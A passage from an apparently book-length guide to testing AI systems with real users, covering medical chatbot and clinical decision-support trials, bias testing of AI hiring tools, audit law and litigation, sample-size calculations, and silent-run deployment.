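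This is not surprising, because an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it. The model doesn't have to find out what the patient left out, or make sure the patient understands which of several suggestions matters most.

Simulated patients did not closely match the human participants either, even though they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients chose the right care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the rates for human participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

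The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing care, its human users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a newer simulator might do better. But a hospital that had relied on this one would have expected too much of the chatbots and worked on the wrong scenarios.

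### Objections to the Oxford trial

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues say that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether users will do better too. Developers could train a model to ask for missing facts and to end with one clear recommendation, which would address both losses in the table. The team used the models through APIs, so it did not test a health product with its own standing instructions.

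Like the volunteers in the customer service tests, the participants were acting out someone else's problem. They were paid £2.25. A real patient can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or confused. Low pay may have led to short messages. But low pay can't easily explain why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, because everyone was paid the same amount.

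Much of the evidence on newer models comes from tests without users. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten invented cases, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one. This suggests that the models give good advice on such cases, but the test did not measure what patients would tell them.

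*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* does cover real users. It analyses 116,890 sessions from 2025 on a symptom checker that offered either a questionnaire or a chat with a language model. People chose the version themselves, so any difference in results between the two may come from the people rather than the software.

Syfrah reproduces the registration of a trial that is closer to what a hospital would need. The trial randomly assigns laypeople to use DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their decisions with their first guesses and with those the model makes alone. Without results from such trials of current models, a hospital can't assume that the Oxford gap has closed or that it remains as large.

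### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis, so they might make better use of a model than the public does. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

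The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 may have helped somewhat or not at all. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it the complete cases with a prompt they had refined beforehand.

This result does not show that GPT-4 was a better doctor. Doctors had already collected and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of making a diagnosis. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because 15 of the 19 points for each case were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. A model can write such lists in seconds, but a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave items out.

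The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Some of the same researchers then redesigned how doctors used the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues did not retrain GPT-4 but wrote instructions that made it analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list agreements and disagreements, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy doctors worked on the same six cases and were randomly assigned to see GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own.

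| Average or median score | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 90% |

The 75% is the score of doctors' first answers, before they saw GPT-4's analysis and could revise them, not the score of a separate control group. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% may therefore come from having a second look, which no doctor had without AI. The comparison between 85% and 75% is better evidence because the two scores come from randomly assigned groups, although the doctors who scored 75% knew that their first answers were not final.

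### Blaming the model or the workflow

GPT-4 alone did no better in the second trial than in the first, and doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials. Everett and colleagues conclude that the gain came from changing how doctors and the model worked together, not from a better model. This reading is reasonable, and it means a buyer should not reject a model just because people did not benefit from one way of using it.

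But the redesign changed several things at once. A member of the research team showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the system. Pasting the case removes the step at which many Oxford participants lost information, which may account for much of the improvement. A doctor in a clinic has no finished case to paste and would first have to question and examine the patient. The doctors in the second trial were also more used to AI; 9% had never tried it, compared with 16% in the first.

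The new workflow also had faults. When doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw GPT-4's analysis, but fell in 8%. GPT-4's answers also tended to follow the doctor's, even though its instructions were to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them beforehand and 3% of the time when it did not. Software that withholds the doctor's answer until the model has finished would be a safer way to get an independent opinion.

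The Oxford trial gave different models to people using the same workflow, and the results hardly depended on the model. Neither trial of doctors made this comparison. To find the source of a failure, a buyer has to test changes to both the model and the workflow, because the remedy may be a better model, a better form for entering the facts or an hour of training.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

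Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work while they write their notes. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes every decision.

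Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much of the work went into making the tool fit a consultation. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic and had to decide when to run them. When a check ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy, the officer had often already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. Penda chose to run a check whenever the officer finished a section of the notes.

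Other problems came up in testing and use:

- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check and another alert, so officers faced a series of pointless windows.
- The tool raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, and Penda relaxed the standard to suit its clinics.
- Early versions showed nothing when all was well, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick solved this.
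- Replies slowed down when many officers used the tool at once. Penda discovered this only by watching officers at work, and rewrote the software to reply in under three seconds on average.

Training mattered too. In the first month, officers with the tool still left serious alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden from them. Penda then appointed experienced users as coaches in each clinic, told officers how they compared with their peers, and taught them to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

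Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its officers. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

| Reduction in errors | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49% once coaching had begun. Coaching may explain much of the larger effect, but Penda was also improving the software during the first month, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

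The raters saw only the notes, which were longer in the group with the tool. An officer who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would appear to have made an error, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Grading by AI models showed a reduction in treatment errors of about 20%, larger than the doctors found, but the models may have given better scores to notes that another model had helped to correct. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

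About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second trial began in April 2025 to find out whether fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Independent Kenyan doctors judged each case without knowing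 which group the officer was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the trial did not show a benefit because the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw figures. There was good reason to adjust, because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. But a buyer should be cautious about an estimate that changes direction when adjusted. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

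Reviewers did rate the notes more highly in the group with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Again, better notes may not mean better care, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this improvement in its headline and mentions the lack of a significant effect on patients only in the text.

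Reviewers judged the tool's advice to be safe and appropriate in 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended only four days before the trial began. Both factors would make the two groups more alike.

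The main outcome may also have missed some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. One case is not enough to estimate how often the tool helps. But if the child had gone home and stayed stable for two weeks, the trial would probably not have counted the missed defect as a failure.

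The review of serious events found no harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. A clinic might reasonably keep a cheap tool that improves notes and has no known harms, as long as the clinic does not claim that patients recover better.

### Designing a user test

As in tests with customers, the participants should resemble the people who will use the system. The Oxford team matched its groups to the UK population, but the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues volunteered for a study of AI and probably liked AI more than most doctors do. A hospital that recruits through its own app will miss patients who avoid apps. Participants also need realistic instructions. If they are shown exactly what to paste, the trial tests a workflow that will exist only in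 hospitals that give the same training.

The most useful comparison when deciding whether to deploy a system is between people using it and people using whatever they use now. Testing the model alone shows how much of its ability is lost in use, but can't show whether patients would be better off without it. If users learn from the system, the tester should randomise users rather than individual cases. At the refund desk, for instance, a clerk who has learned from the assistant's drafts can't forget them when handling a request without one. If the assistant deals directly with customers, the retailer can randomise the customers.

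Choosing which outcome to measure involves a compromise, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains. Some outcomes are easy to attribute to the model, while others, such as deaths, matter more but have many other causes. A test can measure one of each if the tester states beforehand which will determine the result. Patients' own reports need careful interpretation. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

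It also helps to record whether the user supplied the necessary facts, whether the model gave the right advice, and whether the user acted on it. Without these records, the Oxford team would have known that the chatbots failed to help, but not at which stage the failures occurred.

The number of people depends on how common the outcome is and how small a change matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

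*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Outcome | Change to detect | People needed in two groups together |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice of care | 43% to 53% | 780 |
| Right choice of care | 43% to 48% | 3,100 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure | 2% to 1.5% | 21,600 |

These numbers assume that every person's result is independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so a trial that randomises clinicians needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a multiplier of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. At that value, 9,000 patients of 100 officers provide as much information as 6,000 independent patients, but 9,000 patients of ten officers provide only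 as much as 1,500. Adding clinicians therefore improves a trial more than adding patients per clinician.

The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, with a target of 9,000 patients to allow for clustering and dropouts. The estimated benefit was about half that size, at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming an effect that small would take about 36,000 patients under the same assumptions, and detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000. Few hospitals can run such a trial alone, and the model would probably be out of date before the trial ended.

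A test with written scenarios costs far less than a trial with patients. Payments to the 1,298 Oxford participants came to about £2,900. A hospital could repeat such a test whenever it changes the model or the instructions, and save trials with patients for systems that people have already used successfully in the scenarios.

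## Testing effects on the people being judged: the evidence from hiring

A hospital testing a chatbot can ask doctors what the right advice was and call the patients a week later to see how they are. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications usually can't do either kind of check. It learns how well people work only after hiring them, and it rejects most applicants.

### Outcomes the employer never sees

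Suppose an employer hires 100 of 1,000 applicants on a tool's recommendation, and 60 of them do well. If 600 of the 1,000 would have done well, the tool was no better than choosing at random. If only 100 would have, the tool did an excellent job by finding 60 of them. The employer can't tell these cases apart, because it never sees how the 900 people it rejected would have done.

The employer could instead check the tool against its own past decisions, but if its recruiters undervalued people with career gaps, a tool that agreed with them perfectly would too. Even the results for people the employer did hire are hard to interpret, since someone may leave after a month because of the work shifts.

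The tool's effect also depends on how recruiters use its ranking, as at the invented rail operator.

### Paired tests

Even without the missing outcomes, researchers can test the narrower question of whether a decision depends on something that should make no difference, such as the applicant's name. In a paired test, they submit the same application twice and change only that detail. Because both versions deserve the same decision, the researchers don't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview.

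The method is older than language models. In a 2003 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to American employers. Résumés with names common among White Americans received about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

*HALF* (2025) shows how to build such a test for a language model. It matches 500 résumés from a technology job site with suitable vacancies and removes names, pronouns and other signs of identity. It then makes six more versions of each résumé by adding a short phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". The model must accept or reject each of the seven versions. But few applicants describe themselves this way, so a model might treat the phrase differently from a name.

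A paired test can detect only the effects of what the tester changes. The tester should also submit some identical copies to see how often the decision changes by chance.

### Adding a real company to the test

Earlier studies had found that telling models not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias from their decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names, and asked each model whether to invite the applicant to an interview. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias.

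With only these simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a company name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The table shows results for GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, using details about Meta.

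| Prompt | Form of answer | Gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With company details | Yes or no | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| With company details | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With company details and the top-10% rule | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

The gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The largest average gap was about 12 points, and with some individual warnings the gap reached 15. Adding the company details increased the racial gap for Mistral Small, an open model, from 2 points to 11.

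Meta's careers page mentions "people from all backgrounds", so Karvonen and Marks removed all such phrases and repeated the test. The gaps stayed about the same size. They also appeared when the company was General Motors or Palantir, and when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership in a college's alumni network.

For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that checks the models' explanations for signs of bias could therefore miss it.

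These tests left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would include, and compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. The models are also more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. But an employer can't assume that a tool that passed a simple test will still pass when the prompt includes details about the employer's company.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

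Karvonen and Marks propose changing how the model processes race and gender. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts about Black candidates and for texts about White ones. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* along which race changes. While the model reads an application, the program then moves every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

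*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

The term in brackets measures how far the activation is from the midpoint. Subtracting it removes that difference and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The program does the same for gender.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1. It also worked on the college clue, although the directions came from invented texts with stated identities. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

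The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that uses a closed model through a vendor would have to ask the developer to apply it. It also equalises only traits for which someone has found a direction, and Karvonen and Marks did not try it on age or disability.

### Why the bias runs in different directions

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had reached nearly the opposite result. They used three language models to rank résumés for a range of occupations, and the models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%.

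The two studies tested different kinds of models. Wilson and Caliskan used models that convert texts to numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Such models pick up associations between names and occupations from their training text, and users cannot instruct them to be fair. Karvonen and Marks used chat models, which developers train to follow instructions and avoid offensive stereotypes. That training may have made the models overcorrect, although neither study tested this explanation.

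The figures also measure different things. The 85.1% is the share of tests in which White names had a statistically significant advantage, and even a tiny advantage can be significant in a large test. A 9-point gap in interview rates shows how many applicants the bias would affect. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses Wilson and Caliskan's data to show how severe the consequences would be. It notes that they averaged the results for each model or occupation, and large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

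Results can differ even among chat models. Karvonen and Marks cite one study that found gaps of only 1 to 2 points and another that found a bias against men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared several products on different types of job. In one set of tests for human resources jobs, a version of Gemini scored Black men 6.4 points lower and Black women 2.0 points higher, though only the first difference was statistically significant. A test that combined men and women would have shown a drop of about 2 points. With so many combinations of product, job and group, some of the significant results are probably due to chance.

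An employer therefore can't look up which way its tool is biased. It has to run a paired test with the model, instructions, job description and cut-off it will use.

### Résumés written by the same model

Many applicants now write their résumés with AI, which creates a form of bias that has nothing to do with race or gender. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves to equivalent ones written by people. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for quality, and it was stronger in larger models. (Afrasyab found signs of a similar preference among graders of medical answers.)

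An applicant who happened to use the same model as the employer could then gain an advantage, and someone who wrote a résumé unaided would be at a disadvantage. To check for this, an employer can have several models rewrite the same résumés without changing the facts, then compare the scores of the rewrites with those of the originals. Someone has to confirm that the facts are unchanged, because a model may exaggerate when it rewrites a résumé.

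### Recruiters who follow a biased recommendation

Employers often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, tested how well this protects against bias. They asked 528 people to choose among job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, the participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, the participants favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases.

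The participants were not professional recruiters choosing their own colleagues. Such recruiters might take more care. The clinical officers at Penda's clinics, for instance, rarely followed their tool's red alerts in full. Whether people follow AI advice evidently depends on the setting, so an employer has to find out whether its own recruiters follow it.

### AI-led job interviews in the Philippines

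The best evidence in favour of AI in hiring comes from a large field experiment in which AI interviewed applicants and people made the hiring decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible.

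The company randomly assigned 13,557 applications to a human interviewer and 40,103 to an AI voice agent. For the remaining 13,396, the applicant could choose between the two. The voice agent said at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. All applicants who completed an interview then took a language and reasoning test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to offer a job.

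| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. In a survey, 61% of the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people it interviewed would stay.

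The AI probably did better because its interviews were more thorough. They covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews, which gave the person making the decision more information.

AI interviews led to more hires who stayed for a month, but people who started the job were no more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them. By the paper's counts, 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people who started were 6% more likely to stay after an AI interview, but in the paper the 6% refers to people who accepted an offer, many of whom never started. A later version of the paper (2026) reports that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

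### What the applicants preferred

When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. Some may have chosen it for speed, because it was available at any hour. The AI also phoned applicants who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have encouraged some to continue with it.

In a survey, applicants were about equally willing to recommend the company whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. Those interviewed by the AI found it less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, against 6.0% of those interviewed by a person). Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, so these results may not represent all applicants. In the transcripts, 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system failed.

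Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up that used a mathematical model to explore what would happen if employers noticed this. In the model, once employers treat the choice as a sign of ability, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random.

### What the experiment leaves open

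The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and gave them slightly higher scores. They may have been more lenient with those interviews, although similar retention suggests they did not hire worse people. They also took longer to decide after an AI interview, so the whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

PSG's steady supply of vacancies, and its practice of offering a job to anyone above a certain standard, made it easier for the AI to produce more hires. An employer with one post to fill can't make 12% more offers, and would benefit only if the AI helped it choose a better person. Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that the work took place at one company, in one country and in one kind of job.

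The AI in the experiment only collected information, so the results don't show that AI should decide whom to hire. Although the study was very large, it could match only 4,160 applications, about 6% of those randomised, with employment records. It also can't show whether the people the recruiters rejected would have done well. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had no part in the analysis.

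Another field experiment gave AI more influence over who advanced. Human-AI Coevolution, a site that summarises research, reports that 54% of candidates from an AI-led video interview passed the final human interview, compared with 34% of those from ordinary résumé screening. Five months later, 23% of applicants in the AI group had new jobs, compared with 18% in the other group. The AI tended to choose younger people with fewer credentials. That may help people whom résumé screening overlooks, but an employer would want to know why older applicants did less well.

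### New York City's bias audits

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but New York City already requires a bias audit. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and give applicants the required notices before using the tool.

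The audit compares selection rates. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of applicants whom the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most successful group to get the impact ratio. If the tool selects 12% of one group and 15% of the most successful group, the first group's ratio is 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, although a long-standing federal guideline treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

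Enforcement has been weak. New York's State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has particular trouble spotting employers that use AI without saying so. It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

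### Mobley v. Workday

Courts may require more than the city does. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that the software discriminated on all three grounds. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

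On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective claim and to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the claim. The case concerns three features, which each customer switches on and sets up for itself. Workday says they came from two companies and were trained on different data. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated.

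If Workday's description is right, no single test could settle whether "Workday's AI" is biased, because the answer may differ between features and employers. For the same reason, an employer would struggle to rely on a test that Workday ran elsewhere.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have rejections to report. A more informative test would compare how often older applicants advanced before and after an employer switched a feature on. But Workday says the data disclosed in the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

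*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law took effect in October 2026.

### What a selection-rate audit would miss

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The first group contains 200 suitable people, and the tool selects them all. The second contains 250, but the tool selects only 200 and rejects the other 50 because of their names. Both selection rates are 20%, so the impact ratio is 1.0 even though the tool discriminated against people in the second group.

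A tool that picked applicants at random would also have a ratio close to 1. *Fairness Is Not Enough* warns that some of the products it tested seemed unbiased only because they matched keywords and could not really assess a candidate.

For tools that give scores, comparing how many people in each group score above the median can also miss bias. If a recruiter reads only the top 10%, a bias that affects strong candidates can decide who gets an interview without changing those counts. Karvonen and Marks found gaps between groups under this kind of selective rule.

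Combining results from many vacancies can also hide differences between groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment service with about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies. The groups had similar results overall, but there were disparities by salary, age and some combinations of traits. New York's audit would not test for the age disparity because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

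Selection rates can still reveal a bias that paired tests miss. If a tool penalises career gaps, and women have more of them, changing a man's name to a woman's on a résumé won't change the result, but the tool will select women at a lower rate. The table shows which test suits each failure.

| Failure | Would a selection-rate audit detect it? | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| A name changes the decision | Only if it makes the groups' rates differ | Paired test |
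| The tool prefers résumés written by its own model | No | Paired test with rewritten résumés |
| The tool rejects suitable people in every group | No | Assessing a sample of rejected applicants |
| Recruiters follow a wrong ranking | No, if the audit covers only the tool | Experiment with recruiters |
| A neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group | Yes, if the effect is large enough | None needed |

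### A test plan for one screening tool

Suppose the retailer wants to hire 40 refund clerks and receives 2,000 applications. A tool scores the résumés, and recruiters read the top 200. The retailer can test the tool in five steps.

1. **Decide what a suitable applicant is.** The retailer writes a short work sample in which applicants decide ten old refund requests, and sets the pass mark before anyone uses the tool. It should check that the sample is fair to people who have never worked in a shop.

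2. **Run paired tests in the real configuration.** The tool receives the retailer's own job description, company details and instructions. The tester adds one version of a résumé to the 2,000 applications, notes whether it reaches the top 200, then replaces it with the other version. Separate tests change the name, the graduation date (a clue to age), a mention of disability, and the model that wrote the résumé.

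Paired tests, which compare the same résumé under two names, need far fewer cases than comparisons between different people. If one name has an advantage of 3 percentage points and the choice of name changes the result for 6% of résumés, about 520 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. Comparing selection rates of 10% and 13% among different applicants would take about 3,500 people for the same chance. Suppose only the first name reached the top 200 in 26 pairs, and only the second did in 8. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

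3. **Test the recruiters.** The retailer takes old applications, so that no real applicant is at risk, and deliberately gives some strong candidates low scores and some weak ones high scores. It randomly assigns recruiters to see the scores or not. Comparing their choices shows how often the scores lead them to a wrong decision.

4. **Look at the people the tool rejects.** The retailer gives the work sample to all of the top 200 and to 150 people chosen at random from the other 1,800. Suppose 120 of the top 200 pass, and 12 of the 150. If 8% of all the rejected applicants are suitable, the tool has missed about 144 people, more than it found. The 95% interval is wide, from about 80 to 240.

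5. **Compare the groups and the alternatives.** The retailer asks applicants for their age, sex, ethnicity and any disability on a voluntary form that neither the tool nor the recruiters can see. It then compares selection rates at the cut-off of 200, and checks whether suitable people in some groups are more likely to miss it.

In these invented results, the tool misses more than half of the suitable applicants, but it may still improve on the existing process. If the recruiters currently read only the first 200 applications to arrive, they would find about 26 suitable people, compared with the tool's 120.

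The retailer needs only 40 clerks, so it may not care about the 144 people the tool missed. The error matters more to those people, especially if most of them are over 50. A larger sample of rejected applicants would show whether they are, and the retailer should pay for one before it lets the tool decide which applications anyone reads.

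## Silent runs, pilots and the decision to deploy

A work sample, a scripted conversation or a set of old requests can show a good deal about a system, but they don't show how it handles live cases. The final tests use live cases in three steps, and the system can affect more people at each step.

| Step | What it can reveal for the first time | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run: the system works on live cases and nobody acts on its output | Broken data connections, inputs unlike those in the test set, the success rate on current cases | Missing inputs, or a success rate below the threshold |
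| Limited pilot: some cases go to the system and similar ones do not | What people do with the output, and whether results improve | Worse results than in the comparison group, or any harm on a list written beforehand |
| Staged release: the share of cases rises in steps | Rare failures, slow replies under load, changes in behaviour over time | Errors or harms above the limit set for that stage |

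Medical papers recommend much the same order. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's health, puts a small workflow pilot between the silent run and the comparison, to check whether staff understand the output and to see what happens when the system breaks down. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that during a pilot a person should approve each action, the system should have few permissions, and the hospital should already have tested a way to work without the system.

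The steps need not end in full automation. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) write that human review before anyone acts on the output may remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses.

### What silent runs find

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely in its first silent run. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On past images its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a kidney that needs surgery than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.50. In late 2020 the team ran the model on new patients in Toronto without showing doctors its predictions. It scored 0.50, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

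The new patients were younger, and more of them had the problem on the right side. The team gave the model each patient's age and the affected side, which hardly helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent run on other patients. The team needed the second run because it had used the first to find the fault.

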